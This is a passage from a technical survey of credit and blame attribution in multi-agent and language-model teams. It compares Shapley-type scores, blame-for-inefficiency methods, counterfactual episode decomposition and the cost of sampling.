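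The Myerson value assumes that agents without a link can't cooperate. That may be true of programs that exchange only messages, but robots can often coordinate by watching each other or by reacting to the same load. In that case, a Myerson value based only on their radio links would give C too little credit.

Lu and colleagues calculated both values for their teams. For Owen values, they put all the workers in one group and the orchestrator in another. When they removed agents from centralized teams on the research benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, this grouping raised the evenness of the scores from 0.63 to 0.86 on their scale from 0 to 1. The fall in A's score from 8 to 6 is the same kind of effect. On the programming benchmark, the evenness hardly changed.

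The average rank correlation between Owen and Shapley values was 0.91 for removal and 0.79 for replacement of an agent's language model. These averages overstate how similar the two methods are, because half of the team structures had no orchestrator, and without one the Owen value equals the Shapley value by definition. The averages for the other half must therefore be about 0.82 and 0.58. Myerson values also equal Shapley values by construction in three of the four structures, because Lu and colleagues treat every pair of agents in those structures as linked.

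In centralized teams, where workers communicate only through the orchestrator, their version of the Myerson value assumes that the effect of changing two workers is the sum of the effects of changing each, unless the orchestrator changes too. This is because its coalitions consist of the agents that the experimenters have changed, and two workers have no direct link. Duplicated workers can break this assumption. Giving one of them a weaker model may do no harm while the other still works, but giving both a weaker model may harm the team a great deal. The formula would miss this dependence, which an engineer needs to know about.

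### Reading dependence from one conversation

*Semantic Cooperative Games* proposes a different remedy for teams of language models. Its method, SLIC, uses one recorded conversation to reconstruct which agents each part of the answer relied on, rather than running smaller teams. A language model splits the conversation into units of meaning, such as a symptom or a diagnosis, and identifies which agent produced each unit and which earlier units it came from. SLIC then works backwards from the parts of the answer that earned points, finds the smallest sets of agents that could have supported each part, and shares the resulting dividends equally.

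In the paper's medical example, a correct diagnosis is worth 10 points. Agents A and B can reach it together, with A extracting the patient's symptoms and B inferring the diagnosis from them, or C can reach it alone from the original notes. The dividends are 10 for A with B, 10 for C, and −10 for all three. Splitting each dividend equally among its agents gives A and B 5 − 3⅓ = 1⅔ points each and C 10 − 3⅓ = 6⅔. A prescription worth 20 points needs A, B and a fourth agent, D, who receive 6⅔ each. The record shows which agents were alternatives and which were partners, as well as their scores.

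On the 50 HealthBench questions, SLIC's rank correlation with the exact Shapley values was 0.814, well above the 0.575 for leave-one-out. This is good evidence for simple workflows. The agents in this test didn't influence each other, and the researchers excluded grading criteria that their automatic grader scored inconsistently.

A recorded conversation shows only the alternatives that agents used, so a backup agent may not appear in it. Suppose the robots in the running example were language-model agents, and C stayed silent because B had already done the job. The record would contain only A and B, and A, B and C would score 6, 6 and 0 instead of 8, 2 and 2. The paper proves that its scores equal the Shapley values only if the record is complete and no agent's work hides another's or depends on the order of the steps.

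SLIC can also miss an alternative that is in the record. In one HealthBench case, two agents recognised that a patient's ulcers might be leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. Recognising this was worth 7 points. SLIC accepted only the first agent's wording and gave that agent all 7 points, which made it look indispensable even though the second agent had recognised the same thing. The Shapley values were 3.5 each.

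The paper tested the reconstructed links by deleting the supporting information and having the same agent write its message again. In 149 of 160 cases, the conclusion disappeared or became much rarer. This shows that most of the links the method found were real but, as the paper acknowledges, not how many the method missed. If it misses an alternative source, an agent that only duplicates another can appear essential. The results also depend on which language model does the analysis. Four replacement models gave agent rankings that correlated at 0.82 to 0.96 with the original model's, though some agreed on only about 6% of the individual links.

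The formal definition also conflicts with one of the paper's worked examples. It creates links only for units that came from earlier ones, so an agent that introduces a new fact would own no link and receive no credit for it. In the example, such an agent receives half the points.

The paper also covers a team in which every agent has an exact copy. All leave-one-out scores are then necessarily 0, and their rank correlation with the Shapley values is 0. The table for this case repeats SLIC's figures from the original teams without copies, so it confirms that leave-one-out is weak but doesn't show that SLIC handles duplicates.

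In another experiment with four more complex workflows, the researchers inserted errors into one agent's output at a time. The loss of quality broadly followed the SLIC scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 for moderate and severe errors. In some exceptions, an agent that had contributed little to the answer could still ruin it, because the rest of the workflow depended on its position. Even a correct division of credit for a successful run doesn't identify every agent whose failure would be serious.

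### Shapley as a fair division

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that much of this criticism faults it for not measuring how much a team would lose without a player, when Shapley designed it to divide a payoff among players. The two robots at the start of this section have equal roles in all three jobs. Any rule that treats equals equally and distributes exactly 10 points must give them 5 each, so the identical scores result from fairness rather than a defect in Shapley's formula. Leave-one-out can distinguish the jobs only because its scores don't have to add up to the total.

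The reply is convincing when there is something to divide. If three companies each own one of the robots and have to share a payment of 12, leave-one-out would pay the owners of B and C nothing, even though the job needs at least one of those two robots. A split of 8, 2 and 2 is defensible, and so is 6, 3 and 3 if one company owns both B and C.

It is weaker when nobody is paid. A developer who owns all three robots has no reason to treat them fairly, and usually wants to know which one to remove, repair or retrain. Heuillet and colleagues answered such a question about the idle agent in Harvest by taking that agent off the map. The same test works for a pair of suspected duplicates if the developer removes both at once.

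## Can these methods assign blame or explain a single episode?

When a team fails, people usually want to know which agents were at fault in that particular run. Most of the scores described so far instead measure how much an agent adds to a working team, averaged over many episodes.

### What an average leaves open

A robot with a Shapley value of 5 points may have added 5 points in every episode. It may also have added 10 in half of them and nothing in the rest, or added 10 in three quarters of them and lowered the team's score by 10 in the others. The average is 5 in all three cases, so we can't tell from it whether the robot helped or harmed the team in a particular episode. More episodes make the average more precise but don't narrow the range of single results. The exception is a robot that can never do harm and averages exactly 0, because it must have added nothing in practically every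 episode.

Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and examining a single pair of their episodes would not remove it. Chance events differ between the episode with the agent and the one without it, so the difference in reward reflects both the agent's effect and luck. The luck averages out only over many pairs.

### Blame as a share of the shortfall

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, start from what the team failed to achieve. They define its inefficiency as the best return that any joint policy could reach minus the expected return of the policies the agents actually follow. The corresponding amount for a group of agents S is

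Δ_S = (best return if only the members of S change their policies) − (actual return).

This formula compares an agent's behavior with the best it could have done, whereas credit scores compare an agent with its absence. The actual team takes the place of the empty coalition, and an agent "joins" a coalition by starting to play as well as it can. The formula doesn't need a stand-in for an absent agent, but it does require finding the best policies for every group. A team that already plays optimally has an inefficiency of 0 and no blame to share, however unequal its members' contributions are.

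The paper compares five ways of dividing the inefficiency:

- Marginal contribution gives each agent the amount it could have gained by changing alone.
- The Shapley value uses its usual weights, with Δ_S in place of v(S).
- The Banzhaf index does the same with equal weights.
- Max-efficient rationality hands out as much blame as it can without giving any group more than its own Δ_S.
- Average participation, the paper's own method, divides each group's Δ_S equally among its "pivotal" members and averages the results over all nonempty groups. An agent is pivotal if its improvement would make a difference to at least one group.

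In the running example, robots A, B and C earn 12 points if A works with at least one of the others. The table shows each robot's blame in two situations where the team earns nothing.

| Method | All three stand idle | A works, B and C stand idle |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 12, 12 |
| Shapley value | 8, 2, 2 | 0, 6, 6 |
| Banzhaf index | 9, 3, 3 | 0, 6, 6 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 0, 0, 0 | 0 for A, 12 shared by B and C in any proportion |
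| Average participation | 2.3, 1.4, 1.4 | 0, 5.1, 5.1 |

When all three robots are idle, none of them could have earned anything by working alone, so marginal contribution assigns no blame for the loss of 12 points. When only A works, either B or C could have prevented the same loss by working too, so marginal contribution assigns them 12 points of blame each, or 24 in total.

### Which properties the methods have

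Triantafyllou and colleagues judge the methods by a list of properties. All five methods give 0 to an agent whose improvement would never help. The table shows four properties on which they differ.

| Property | Requirement | Methods that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Total blame is at most the inefficiency | Shapley value, max-efficient rationality, average participation |
| Efficiency | Total blame equals the inefficiency | Shapley value |
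| Rationality | No group gets more blame than the return it could have gained by changing on its own | Max-efficient rationality |
| Performance monotonicity | An agent that switches to a policy with an equal or higher team return, while the others stay the same, gets no more blame than before | Marginal contribution |

A fifth property, Blackstone consistency, requires that when an investigator has to estimate the agents' policies, no agent receives more blame than it would if the investigator knew them exactly. The name comes from the jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

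In the robot example, when all three robots are idle, the Banzhaf index violates validity because it assigns 15 points of blame for a loss of 12. The Shapley value violates rationality because it assigns 8 points to A, although A could have gained nothing without help. Max-efficient rationality avoids both problems by assigning no blame to any robot, but an investigator learns nothing from that result.

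### How better play can bring more blame

A violation of performance monotonicity is harder to spot. The paper demonstrates it with a game in which two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. If both choose 0, the team earns 0. If at least one chooses 2 and neither chooses 1, it earns 2. For every other combination, it earns 0.9. Agent 2 chooses 0 throughout, while agent 1 switches from 0 to 1.

| | Agent 1 chooses 0 | Agent 1 chooses 1 |
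|---|---|---|
| Actual return | 0 | 0.9 |
| Best return if only agent 1 changes | 2 | 2 |
| Best return if only agent 2 changes | 2 | 0.9 |
| Inefficiency | 2 | 1.1 |
| Shapley blame for agent 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Shapley blame for agent 2 | 1 | 0 |

Agent 1's switch raises the team's return by 0.9, but it also raises agent 1's blame from 1 to 1.1. Before the switch, either agent could have fixed the problem by choosing 2, so they share the blame equally. After the switch, nothing agent 2 does can help, so agent 1 gets all the blame for the shortfall, even though the shortfall is smaller.

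A different formula can't avoid this while keeping the other properties. Any method that treats equal agents equally and assigns blame that adds up exactly to the inefficiency must give each agent a blame of 1 in the left-hand column. If it also gives 0 to an agent whose improvement would never help, it must give agent 1 a blame of 1.1 in the right-hand column. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no method can combine these three properties with performance monotonicity.

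The figure of 1.1 is a reasonable description, because only agent 1 could still recover the missing points. But it is a bad penalty, because an agent minimising its own Shapley blame would go back to choosing 0. Marginal contribution gives the right incentive, since it falls from 2 to 1.1 after the switch.

Agent 1's blame under average participation also falls here, from 1 to 0.73, but this method's guarantee is weaker than full performance monotonicity because it covers only policy changes that leave the set of pivotal agents the same. Agent 2 stops being pivotal in this game, so the guarantee doesn't apply. If the combinations that earn 0.9 earned only 0.1, agent 1's switch would still help the team, but agent 1's blame under average participation would rise from 1 to 1.27.

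### Tests with known and estimated policies

The paper's first experiment produced the same failure in a less artificial task. One agent steered an actor through a grid with dangerous squares, and a second agent could override any move for a small penalty. The steering agent followed an optimal policy 40% of the time and a partly mistaken one otherwise. The researchers trained several versions of the second agent, each with a different belief about that percentage. Under marginal contribution and average participation, the second agent received the least blame when its belief was correct. Under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which are identical for two agents, it received less blame with a wrong belief than with the correct one.

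The second experiment varied how many agents had to cooperate. Four agents with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 repeatedly chose between two levels of a graph, and all four always chose the wrong one. A step succeeded if the combined weight of the agents on the right level reached a threshold. The weights and thresholds determine the total blame each method assigns, shown here as a percentage of the inefficiency.

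| Smallest number of agents that had to change | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 125 | 0 | 33 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 0 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 7 |

Marginal contribution assigns each agent blame for the entire loss when any one of them could have prevented it alone, but assigns no blame when two agents had to change together. Average participation never assigns more total blame than the loss, but it accounts for a smaller share of the loss as the task requires more coordination. A low average participation score may therefore mean that several agents had to change to fix the failure.

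Triantafyllou and colleagues then assumed that an investigator knows the agents' policies only up to some maximum error. They tried three ways of calculating Shapley blame:

- Using the best single estimate of the policies typically gave some agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the error.
- Assuming the best-performing policies that fit the evidence kept the total from being too high, but could still give one agent too much.
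- Giving each agent a lower limit on its blame under all the policies that fit the evidence never over-blamed anyone. It also handed out less blame as the error grew.

Only the cautious third version is Blackstone-consistent. When the researchers made the other methods cautious in the same way, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality soon assigned no blame. Average participation stayed closest to the blame it would assign with known policies, while the Shapley value assigned more blame in total. Average participation may have stayed close partly because it had less blame to get wrong. The paper notes that a method that always assigned 0 would be perfectly robust by this measure.

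All these results concern expected returns. If a team with an optimal policy loses through bad luck, its inefficiency is still 0, so none of the five methods assigns blame to any agent. That is a sensible judgment of the policies, but it doesn't explain the loss.

### Replaying one episode with the same luck

To explain one episode, a method has to change an agent's action and leave the luck as it was. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, do this with a structural causal model. Each state in the model is a fixed function of the previous state, the previous actions and a noise variable:

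sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, uₜ).

The noise uₜ stands for all the chance events at that step. Each agent's action likewise depends on the current state and a noise variable of its own. Once all the noise values are given, nothing in the episode is random.

Suppose a robot can carry a parcel by route X, which succeeds on 50% of days, or route Y, which succeeds on 80%. It took X and failed. Let u be a number between 0 and 1 that describes the day's conditions, with every value equally likely. Route X succeeds if u is below 0.5, and route Y succeeds if u is below 0.8. The calculation has three steps:

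1. The failure on X shows that u was at least 0.5 that day.
2. The program keeps that knowledge and changes the route to Y.
3. Y succeeds for values of u between 0.5 and 0.8, which is three fifths of the values still possible.

The answer is therefore 60%. This is lower than Y's 80% success rate across all days because the failure is evidence that this day was worse than average. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the total counterfactual effect of switching to Y is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6.

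In a long episode, the program draws many sets of noise values that fit the recording. For each set, it recomputes everything after the changed action. The 2024 paper used 100 draws per effect. In its leading example, a clinician and an AI system treat a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the treatment fails. At step 10, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation to use mechanical ventilation. With drugs that raise blood pressure instead, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success.

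### Through the other agents or through the world

An effect of 82% doesn't show how the different action would have helped. It might have changed the patient's condition directly, or it might have led the clinician and the AI to make better decisions afterwards. To separate these possibilities, the method imagines a mixed episode. In it, the original action stays in place, but everyone acts from then on as they would have acted after the changed action. The total effect then splits into two parts:

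changed − actual = (mixed − actual) + (changed − mixed).

The first part, which the paper calls the total agent-specific effect, runs through the agents' later actions. The second runs through the state of the world. In the sepsis example, the agents' later actions accounted for 45.6% of the effect and the patient's state for 54.4%.

The two parts always add up to the total effect because the outcome of the mixed episode cancels out, but their sizes depend on which mixed episode is used. Suppose a robot left a door shut, and opening it would have let a teammate walk through and earn 10 points. In the paper's mixed episode, the door stays shut and the teammate walks towards it anyway. The team earns nothing, so the whole effect of 10 is attributed to the state of the world. One could just as well use a mixed episode in which the door is open and the teammate stays where it was. The team again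 earns nothing, but the whole effect is now attributed to the teammate's reaction. Earning the points requires both the open door and the reaction, so the attribution depends on which is changed first.

Shapley values then divide the agents' part among them. To evaluate a coalition S, the method has the members of S act as they would have after the change, while the other agents repeat their recorded actions. Averaging each agent's marginal contributions as usual gives scores that add up to the agents' part.

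The method attributes the part of the effect that passes through the environment to states instead of agents. Each state's share depends on how much knowing the chance events at that step would reduce uncertainty about that part. The shares identify the steps where chance contributed to uncertainty in the estimate, which may not be the steps with the largest effects.

### Deliveries and patients

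In the paper's first test, a language model gave instructions to two trained actors that collected objects in a grid world and delivered them for points. Both actors had to pick up a pink object. The researchers changed one action so that actor 2 took a green one. The language model would then have sent actor 2 to the green delivery point.

The Shapley values attributed the agents' entire share of the effect to actor 2's later moves. Actor 1 received no share because it wouldn't have behaved differently. The language model also received none, although its new instruction would have redirected actor 2. This is because the coalitions are defined so that actor 2 makes its new moves whether or not the language model is a member. An agent that affects the world only by instructing others therefore receives no share, so these scores are a poor guide to the role of a planner or manager.

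The state scores fell from one penalty square to the next along actor 2's new route. All four squares had the same average penalty, but the penalties varied less on the later ones.

The second test used 600 failed treatments from the sepsis simulator. At each step, the AI recommended one of eight treatments and the clinician could override it. The analysis included only the 8,728 alternative actions whose total effect was at least 0.8, so the results describe only decisive moments. The sum of the clinician's and the AI's separately measured effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95%. The Shapley values added up to the joint effect because they are defined to do so.

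The researchers also varied how much the clinician trusted the AI. The clinician's share fell as trust rose and reached 0 when the clinician never overrode a recommendation. This is a useful check, because an agent that never intervenes can't pass on any effect, but it doesn't test whether the intermediate shares are right.

The method explains the effect of one chosen action but doesn't divide an episode's result among the agents. An investigator still has to decide which action to change, and there were thousands of decisive alternatives in the 600 failures alone.

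### The answer depends on the causal model

The 60% figure for route Y assumed that any day good enough for X is also good enough for Y. Ordinary records can't confirm this, because the robot takes only one route a day. If luck on the two routes were independent, Y would have had an 80% chance of succeeding. If Y succeeded on every day when X fails, the figure would be 100%. All three models fit the same success rates, so even unlimited data of this kind would only show that the answer lies between 60% and 100%.

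Triantafyllou and colleagues choose among such models by assuming that the noise variables are independent and that the model satisfies "noise monotonicity". This means that each variable's possible values have an order, and a higher noise value never moves the result down in that order, whatever happened before. The assumption always leads to a single answer. For any set of observed frequencies, some model that satisfies the assumption fits the data, so a good fit is no evidence that the assumption is true.

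The researchers designed the grid world to satisfy the assumption, and their estimates agreed with the true values. For the sepsis simulator, whose underlying causal model they didn't know, they repeated the analysis with five other randomly chosen orders and found similar average shares. This is reassuring about the averages, but the explanation of an individual patient's case could still change with the order. All six analyses assumed noise monotonicity, so they don't show what would happen without it.

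The paper suggests that future methods could report a range of possible effects where the data are consistent with more than one answer. For route Y, the range would be 60% to 100%. A developer with full control of a simulator is in a better position, because the program itself is the causal model. Moghaddasi's wildfire replays, which reused the original random numbers, needed no such assumption.

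### Failures in teams of language models

Teams of language models usually leave a complete written record but no causal model. *BLADE* (2026) uses this record to identify one responsible agent and the step with the decisive error, without access to the correct answer. It first reconstructs which messages each decision drew on. A separate model then checks how each decision used that information, and the final diagnosis is based on the entire record. These reconstructed links guide the checks but don't determine who is responsible.

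Blaming a single agent makes sense if one agent's mistake ruined the run, but it would be misleading in two cases from the running example. If all three robots are idle, no single robot could have prevented the loss, and if only A works, either B or C could have prevented it.

Incomplete records cause a more basic problem. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log contains the second agent's call but not the first agent's request. The paper proposes measuring the fraction of actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain. It describes tracing the real cause through such chains as a largely open problem.

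### Causing, being to blame and being responsible

Even a correct causal analysis doesn't settle who deserves blame in the ordinary sense. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws on psychological theories that distinguish whether an agent helped to cause an outcome, whether it was responsible, and whether it deserves blame. Judgments of responsibility and blame also depend on intentions, control and excuses, and an excuse can reduce blame even when responsibility remains.

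The sepsis example shows one way to move from cause to blame. The 2024 paper suggests that the clinician could have been expected to foresee the treatment's effect on the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar version of the AI would respond. If so, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for that action, made up of 54.4% for the effect through the patient's state and about 19% for the clinician's own later decisions. The percentages come from the causal model, but someone has to judge separately what the clinician could foresee.

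In an example from *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), a driver brakes at a yellow light and a lorry too heavy to stop in time hits his car from behind. The paper uses a counterfactual notion of responsibility, under which the lorry driver isn't responsible because he couldn't have prevented the collision by braking, although many people would ask why he was driving so close behind. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also accounts for what each agent was capable of, and examines how agents should act if they expect a penalty for their share of responsibility.

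Blame can depend more on rules and duties than on what an agent could have prevented. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2021) describe two cars that collide at a junction. One driver ignored a stop sign but, by assumption, could not have avoided the accident. The other obeyed every rule but would probably have avoided it by speeding. A score based on inefficiency assigns more blame to the driver who obeyed the law.

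## What does it cost to compute the scores?

Comparing a team with smaller versions of itself requires running or replaying those smaller teams, or estimating their outcomes. The amount of computation depends on how many coalition values a score needs and how many episodes it takes to measure each one.

Leave-one-out scores for all n agents require n + 1 values, one for the full team and one for each team with a single agent removed. Exact Shapley values require the values of all 2ⁿ coalitions.

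| Agents | Leave-one-out | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |

Heuillet and colleagues point out that calculating each agent's score separately means going through n·2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, which is more than 10 million for 20 agents. Storing and reusing each coalition's value reduces this to 2ⁿ. The Banzhaf index and the interaction index use the same 2ⁿ values, so they can be computed without running more episodes.

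COMA needs no new episodes to compute its scores, only one pass through its critic per agent at each step. However, the critic must be trained, and its errors affect the scores.

When outcomes are partly random, each coalition has to be run many times to estimate its average score. If each needs 100 episodes, leave-one-out for 20 agents takes 2,100 episodes (21 coalitions), and exact Shapley values take about 105 million (2^20 coalitions).

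### Sampling random orderings

The usual way to avoid evaluating all 2ⁿ coalitions is to sample orders in which the agents could join. The program draws a random order, adds the agents one at a time and runs one episode with each resulting coalition. The change in outcome when an agent joins is a noisy estimate of its Shapley value. The program does this for m orders and averages each agent's estimates.

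Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to be from its expected value. If every outcome lies between 0 and 1, every change lies between −1 and 1. For one agent and an error of ε, the inequality gives

P(error of at least ε) ≤ 2·exp(−mε²/2).

The probability that at least one of n agents has such an error is at most n times as large. Setting 2n·exp(−mε²/2) equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for m gives

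m ≥ (2/ε²)·ln(2n/δ).

With 10 agents, the bound gives 800·ln(400), or about 4,800, orderings for 95% confidence that every score is within 0.05 of its true value. Each ordering takes ten episodes if the empty coalition is known to earn nothing, so the total is about 48,000 episodes. The bound already accounts for randomness in both the episodes and the choice of orderings.

The number of orderings needed grows slowly with the size of the team but faster with the precision required. Twenty agents need about 5,350 orderings, or 107,000 episodes, which is about a tenth of the number of possible coalitions. Halving the error quadruples the number of episodes.

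### Why the bound can exceed the number of coalitions

Ten agents can form only 1,024 coalitions. If a given coalition always earns the same amount, 1,024 episodes are enough to calculate the Shapley values exactly, and most of the 48,000 would repeat coalitions already measured. The bound includes these repeats and allows for the largest possible variation in an agent's contribution. If the measured contributions had a standard deviation of 0.2, a normal approximation would give only about 130 orderings, or 1,300 episodes.

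With noisy outcomes, one episode per coalition no longer gives exact values. By Hoeffding's inequality, 56 episodes for each of the 1,024 coalitions would give the same guarantee as before. That is about 57,000 episodes, slightly more than sampling orderings needs.

But repeating every coalition equally often wastes episodes. The Shapley formula gives the most weight to the empty coalition, the full team, and the coalitions of one or nine agents. If all coalitions are equally noisy, these 22 account for 91% of the variance in a score. Running each of them 200 times and each of the other 1,002 seven times gives the same guarantee with about 11,400 episodes. This is less than a quarter of the episodes that the orderings need, because every episode helps to estimate all ten scores. In an ordering, an episode helps to estimate at most two scores, those of the agent that has just joined and the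 next agent to join.

### How a sampling error produces the Banzhaf index

Some programs draw coalitions of the other agents without using orderings. They run each coalition with and without the agent they are scoring and average the differences. The result depends on the probability of drawing each coalition.

In the running example, if the program samples the four coalitions of the other robots with equal probability, more samples bring robot A's average score closer to its Banzhaf index of 9, not its Shapley value of 8. To estimate the Shapley value, the program must first draw a coalition size (0, 1 or 2) with equal probability and then a coalition of that size. A's average contributions for the three sizes are 0, 12 and 12, and their mean is 8.

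The difference can be much larger in bigger teams. In a team of 20, about 98% of the possible coalitions of the other 19 agents have between 5 and 14 members, but the Shapley formula gives those sizes only half of the total weight. Suppose the team earns 20 points only if all 20 agents take part. Each agent's Shapley value is 1, but a program that draws all coalitions with equal probability would almost always estimate it as 0.

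Published descriptions of agent-attribution methods often leave this point unclear. The paper on Shapley Counterfactual Credits doesn't give the probabilities, and neither do Heuillet and colleagues. Their pseudocode counts "coalition permutations", which suggests orderings, but Mahjoub and colleagues describe the same method as drawing at random from all possible coalitions without the agent. Such draws would give the Banzhaf index if every coalition were equally likely.

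Developers can test a sampler on the running example. A correct sampler's estimates approach 8, 2 and 2, which add up to 12, while the estimates of one that draws all coalitions equally often approach 9, 3 and 3. A team of two can't reveal this error, because both ways of sampling then give the same scores.

### Pairing seeds and covering every size

A random seed is the number from which a simulator generates its chance events. If the program uses the same seed for the episodes with and without an agent, both teams face the same starting positions and chance events, and much of the noise cancels. If each outcome has variance σ² and the two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Ignoring any variation between coalitions, a correlation of 0.9 means the program needs only a tenth as many pairs as it would with independent episodes. The wildfire replays described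 earlier showed how large the effect can be.

Using the same seed isn't always enough. If a stand-in draws random actions from the simulator's sequence of random numbers, it changes the numbers used for the rest of the episode. Giving the weather, the starting positions and each agent separate sequences avoids this.

Stratified sampling removes another source of variation by drawing a fixed number of coalitions of each size. Robot A's contribution depends only on how many robots are already there. It is 0 if there are none and 12 if there are one or two, so averaging one draw of each size gives exactly 8. With unrestricted draws, a single measurement has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. The gain is smaller for B because its contribution to a single robot also depends on which robot that is. It is 12 for A and 0 for C.

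### Fitting a regression to the coalition values

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017 to explain predictions, estimates all the scores at once. It looks for numbers x₁ to xₙ whose sums come as close as possible to the measured coalition values, by minimising

Σ_S w(S)·[v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} xᵢ]².

The xᵢ must add up to v(full team) − v(∅). With k agents in S, the weight w(S) is 1/[k(n − k)·C(n, k)], where C(n, k) is the number of coalitions of k agents. In 1988, Charnes and colleagues proved that if the sum includes every coalition except the empty one and the full team, the best fit is exactly the Shapley values. In the running example, all six of these coalitions have the same weight, and the best fit is 8, 2 and 2.

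KernelSHAP saves evaluations by fitting the xᵢ to the values of a sample of coalitions. As in the complete table, every value helps estimate every agent's score. If the agents' contributions add up, a sample with enough different coalitions gives the exact answer. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, suggest that much of the method's practical success depends on how close the coalition values are to this additive case. KernelSHAP should therefore work less well for teams whose members depend strongly on one another.

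One improvement is to evaluate each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the agents left out. This helps because Shapley values depend only on the differences v(S) − v(complement of S), as Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) prove in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. In the running example, if A alone and B with C both earned 12 more points, the difference between them would stay the same, and so would the Shapley values of 8, 2 and 2. Evaluating both coalitions lets the regression separate these differences from the part of v that doesn't affect the Shapley values. Mayer and Wüthrich had earlier shown that KernelSHAP with such pairs is exact when agents interact at most two at a time.

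The software paper *shapr* (2025) reports tests by Olsen and Jullum in which complementary pairs and corrected weights matched standard KernelSHAP with only 5% to 50% of the coalitions.

Leverage SHAP (Musco and Witter, 2025) changes which coalitions the program samples. *RelShap* (2026) describes this sampling as stratified by coalition size, with each size equally likely in the basic version. According to *PolySHAP* (2026), the number of samples needed for a given quality of fit grows only slightly faster than the number of players. Even with a good fit to the sampled problem, the scores can have sizeable errors if an additive formula describes the team badly.

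Witter and colleagues deal with this by fitting a more flexible model, such as a set of decision trees, and calculating that model's Shapley values. They then use sampled coalitions to estimate the model's errors and correct the scores. Across eight datasets, this method, Regression MSR, had up to 11 times lower error than random orderings, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP. But with few evaluations, the decision-tree version did worse than KernelSHAP.

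OddSHAP, the method of Fumagalli and colleagues, uses decision trees to find the groups of players that matter most, then fits a regression to the part of their effects that influences Shapley values. The table shows the mean squared error of random orderings divided by that of the method, for three of their eight tests, at about 100 evaluations per player. A value below 1 means the method did worse.

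| Method | 14 players | 30 players | 101 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage SHAP | 8 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Regression MSR | 20 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| OddSHAP | 13 | 26 | 21 |

The squared error of random orderings is inversely proportional to the number of evaluations, so a value of 8 means that random orderings would need about eight times as many evaluations to match the other method's error. OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight tests, but Regression MSR beat it in two of them.

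These tests used the methods to explain prediction models, not to score agents in a team. A model's output for a given input usually needs to be computed only once, whereas a coalition's value has to be estimated from repeated episodes because each outcome depends partly on luck. The regression methods should still help with teams because they reuse every episode, but these ratios may not hold for teams.

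### Reported times and bills

Heuillet and colleagues report that Harvest with five agents took about 1 hour on a six-core processor for 100 samples per agent, 5 hours for 500 and 10 hours for 1,000. Computing time also grows with the size of the team, because their method runs two episodes per sample for each agent, although they write that it depends only on the number of samples. With five agents and 1,000 samples each, the method runs 10,000 episodes, which take about 3.6 seconds each.

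For a team this small, sampling was a poor use of the time. Five agents form only 32 coalitions, so the same 10 hours would have been enough to run each one for 312 episodes. If all coalitions are equally noisy, the exact formula would have had about a third as much variance due to chance as sampling did, and there would have been no doubt about which index it measured.

Mahjoub and colleagues timed both of their scores in the foraging game with 2 to 50 agents. Exact Shapley values for 20 agents took about two hours for a single time step, so an episode of 50 steps would take more than four days. That is roughly 7 milliseconds for each of about a million coalitions. At that speed, the 21 evaluations for Agent Importance would take about 0.15 seconds. Each additional agent doubles the Shapley time, so 30 agents would take 85 days per step.

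Agent Importance's simulator copies also take up memory. Most of the experiments had 5 GB per run, but the timing tests had 5, 15, 30 or 200 GB, depending on the number of agents. Mahjoub and colleagues warn that the memory use rules out heavier simulators. A program could save memory by making and discarding one copy at a time. Simulators that store their full state as plain data don't need copies, since the program can restart from any saved state.

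In teams of language models, the cost can be measured in money. The table shows what Lu and colleagues paid to score agents by removing them, for one run of all four team structures.

| Benchmark | Leave-one-out | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | $213 | $705 |
| WorkBench | $44 | $145 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | $1,857 | $4,165 |
| LiveCodeBench | $625 | $1,354 |

With four to six agents, exact Shapley values require three to nine times as many coalitions as leave-one-out. The savings in the table are only 2.2- to 3.3-fold because leave-one-out runs nearly complete teams, while many of the other coalitions are small and take less computation to run.

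Lu and colleagues report that leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens, the units of text by which providers charge, across four interventions. The highest figure comes from replacing models in WorkBench, where the dollar cost fell only 5.3-fold. Other totals in the paper imply savings of 2.6 to 7.6 times, so the extremes are uncertain.

Asking a language model to judge the PlanCraft coalitions cost $27 instead of $705, but its judgments were often wrong. When the goal was to improve agents' instructions, leave-one-out used 79% fewer tokens than Shapley values and led to almost equally good choices.

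### Matching the method to the budget

During training, an algorithm needs a score at every step. Difference rewards are a good choice if a formula or a copy of the simulator can supply the counterfactual rewards with little computation. COMA suits tasks where neither is available, provided its critic is accurate enough.

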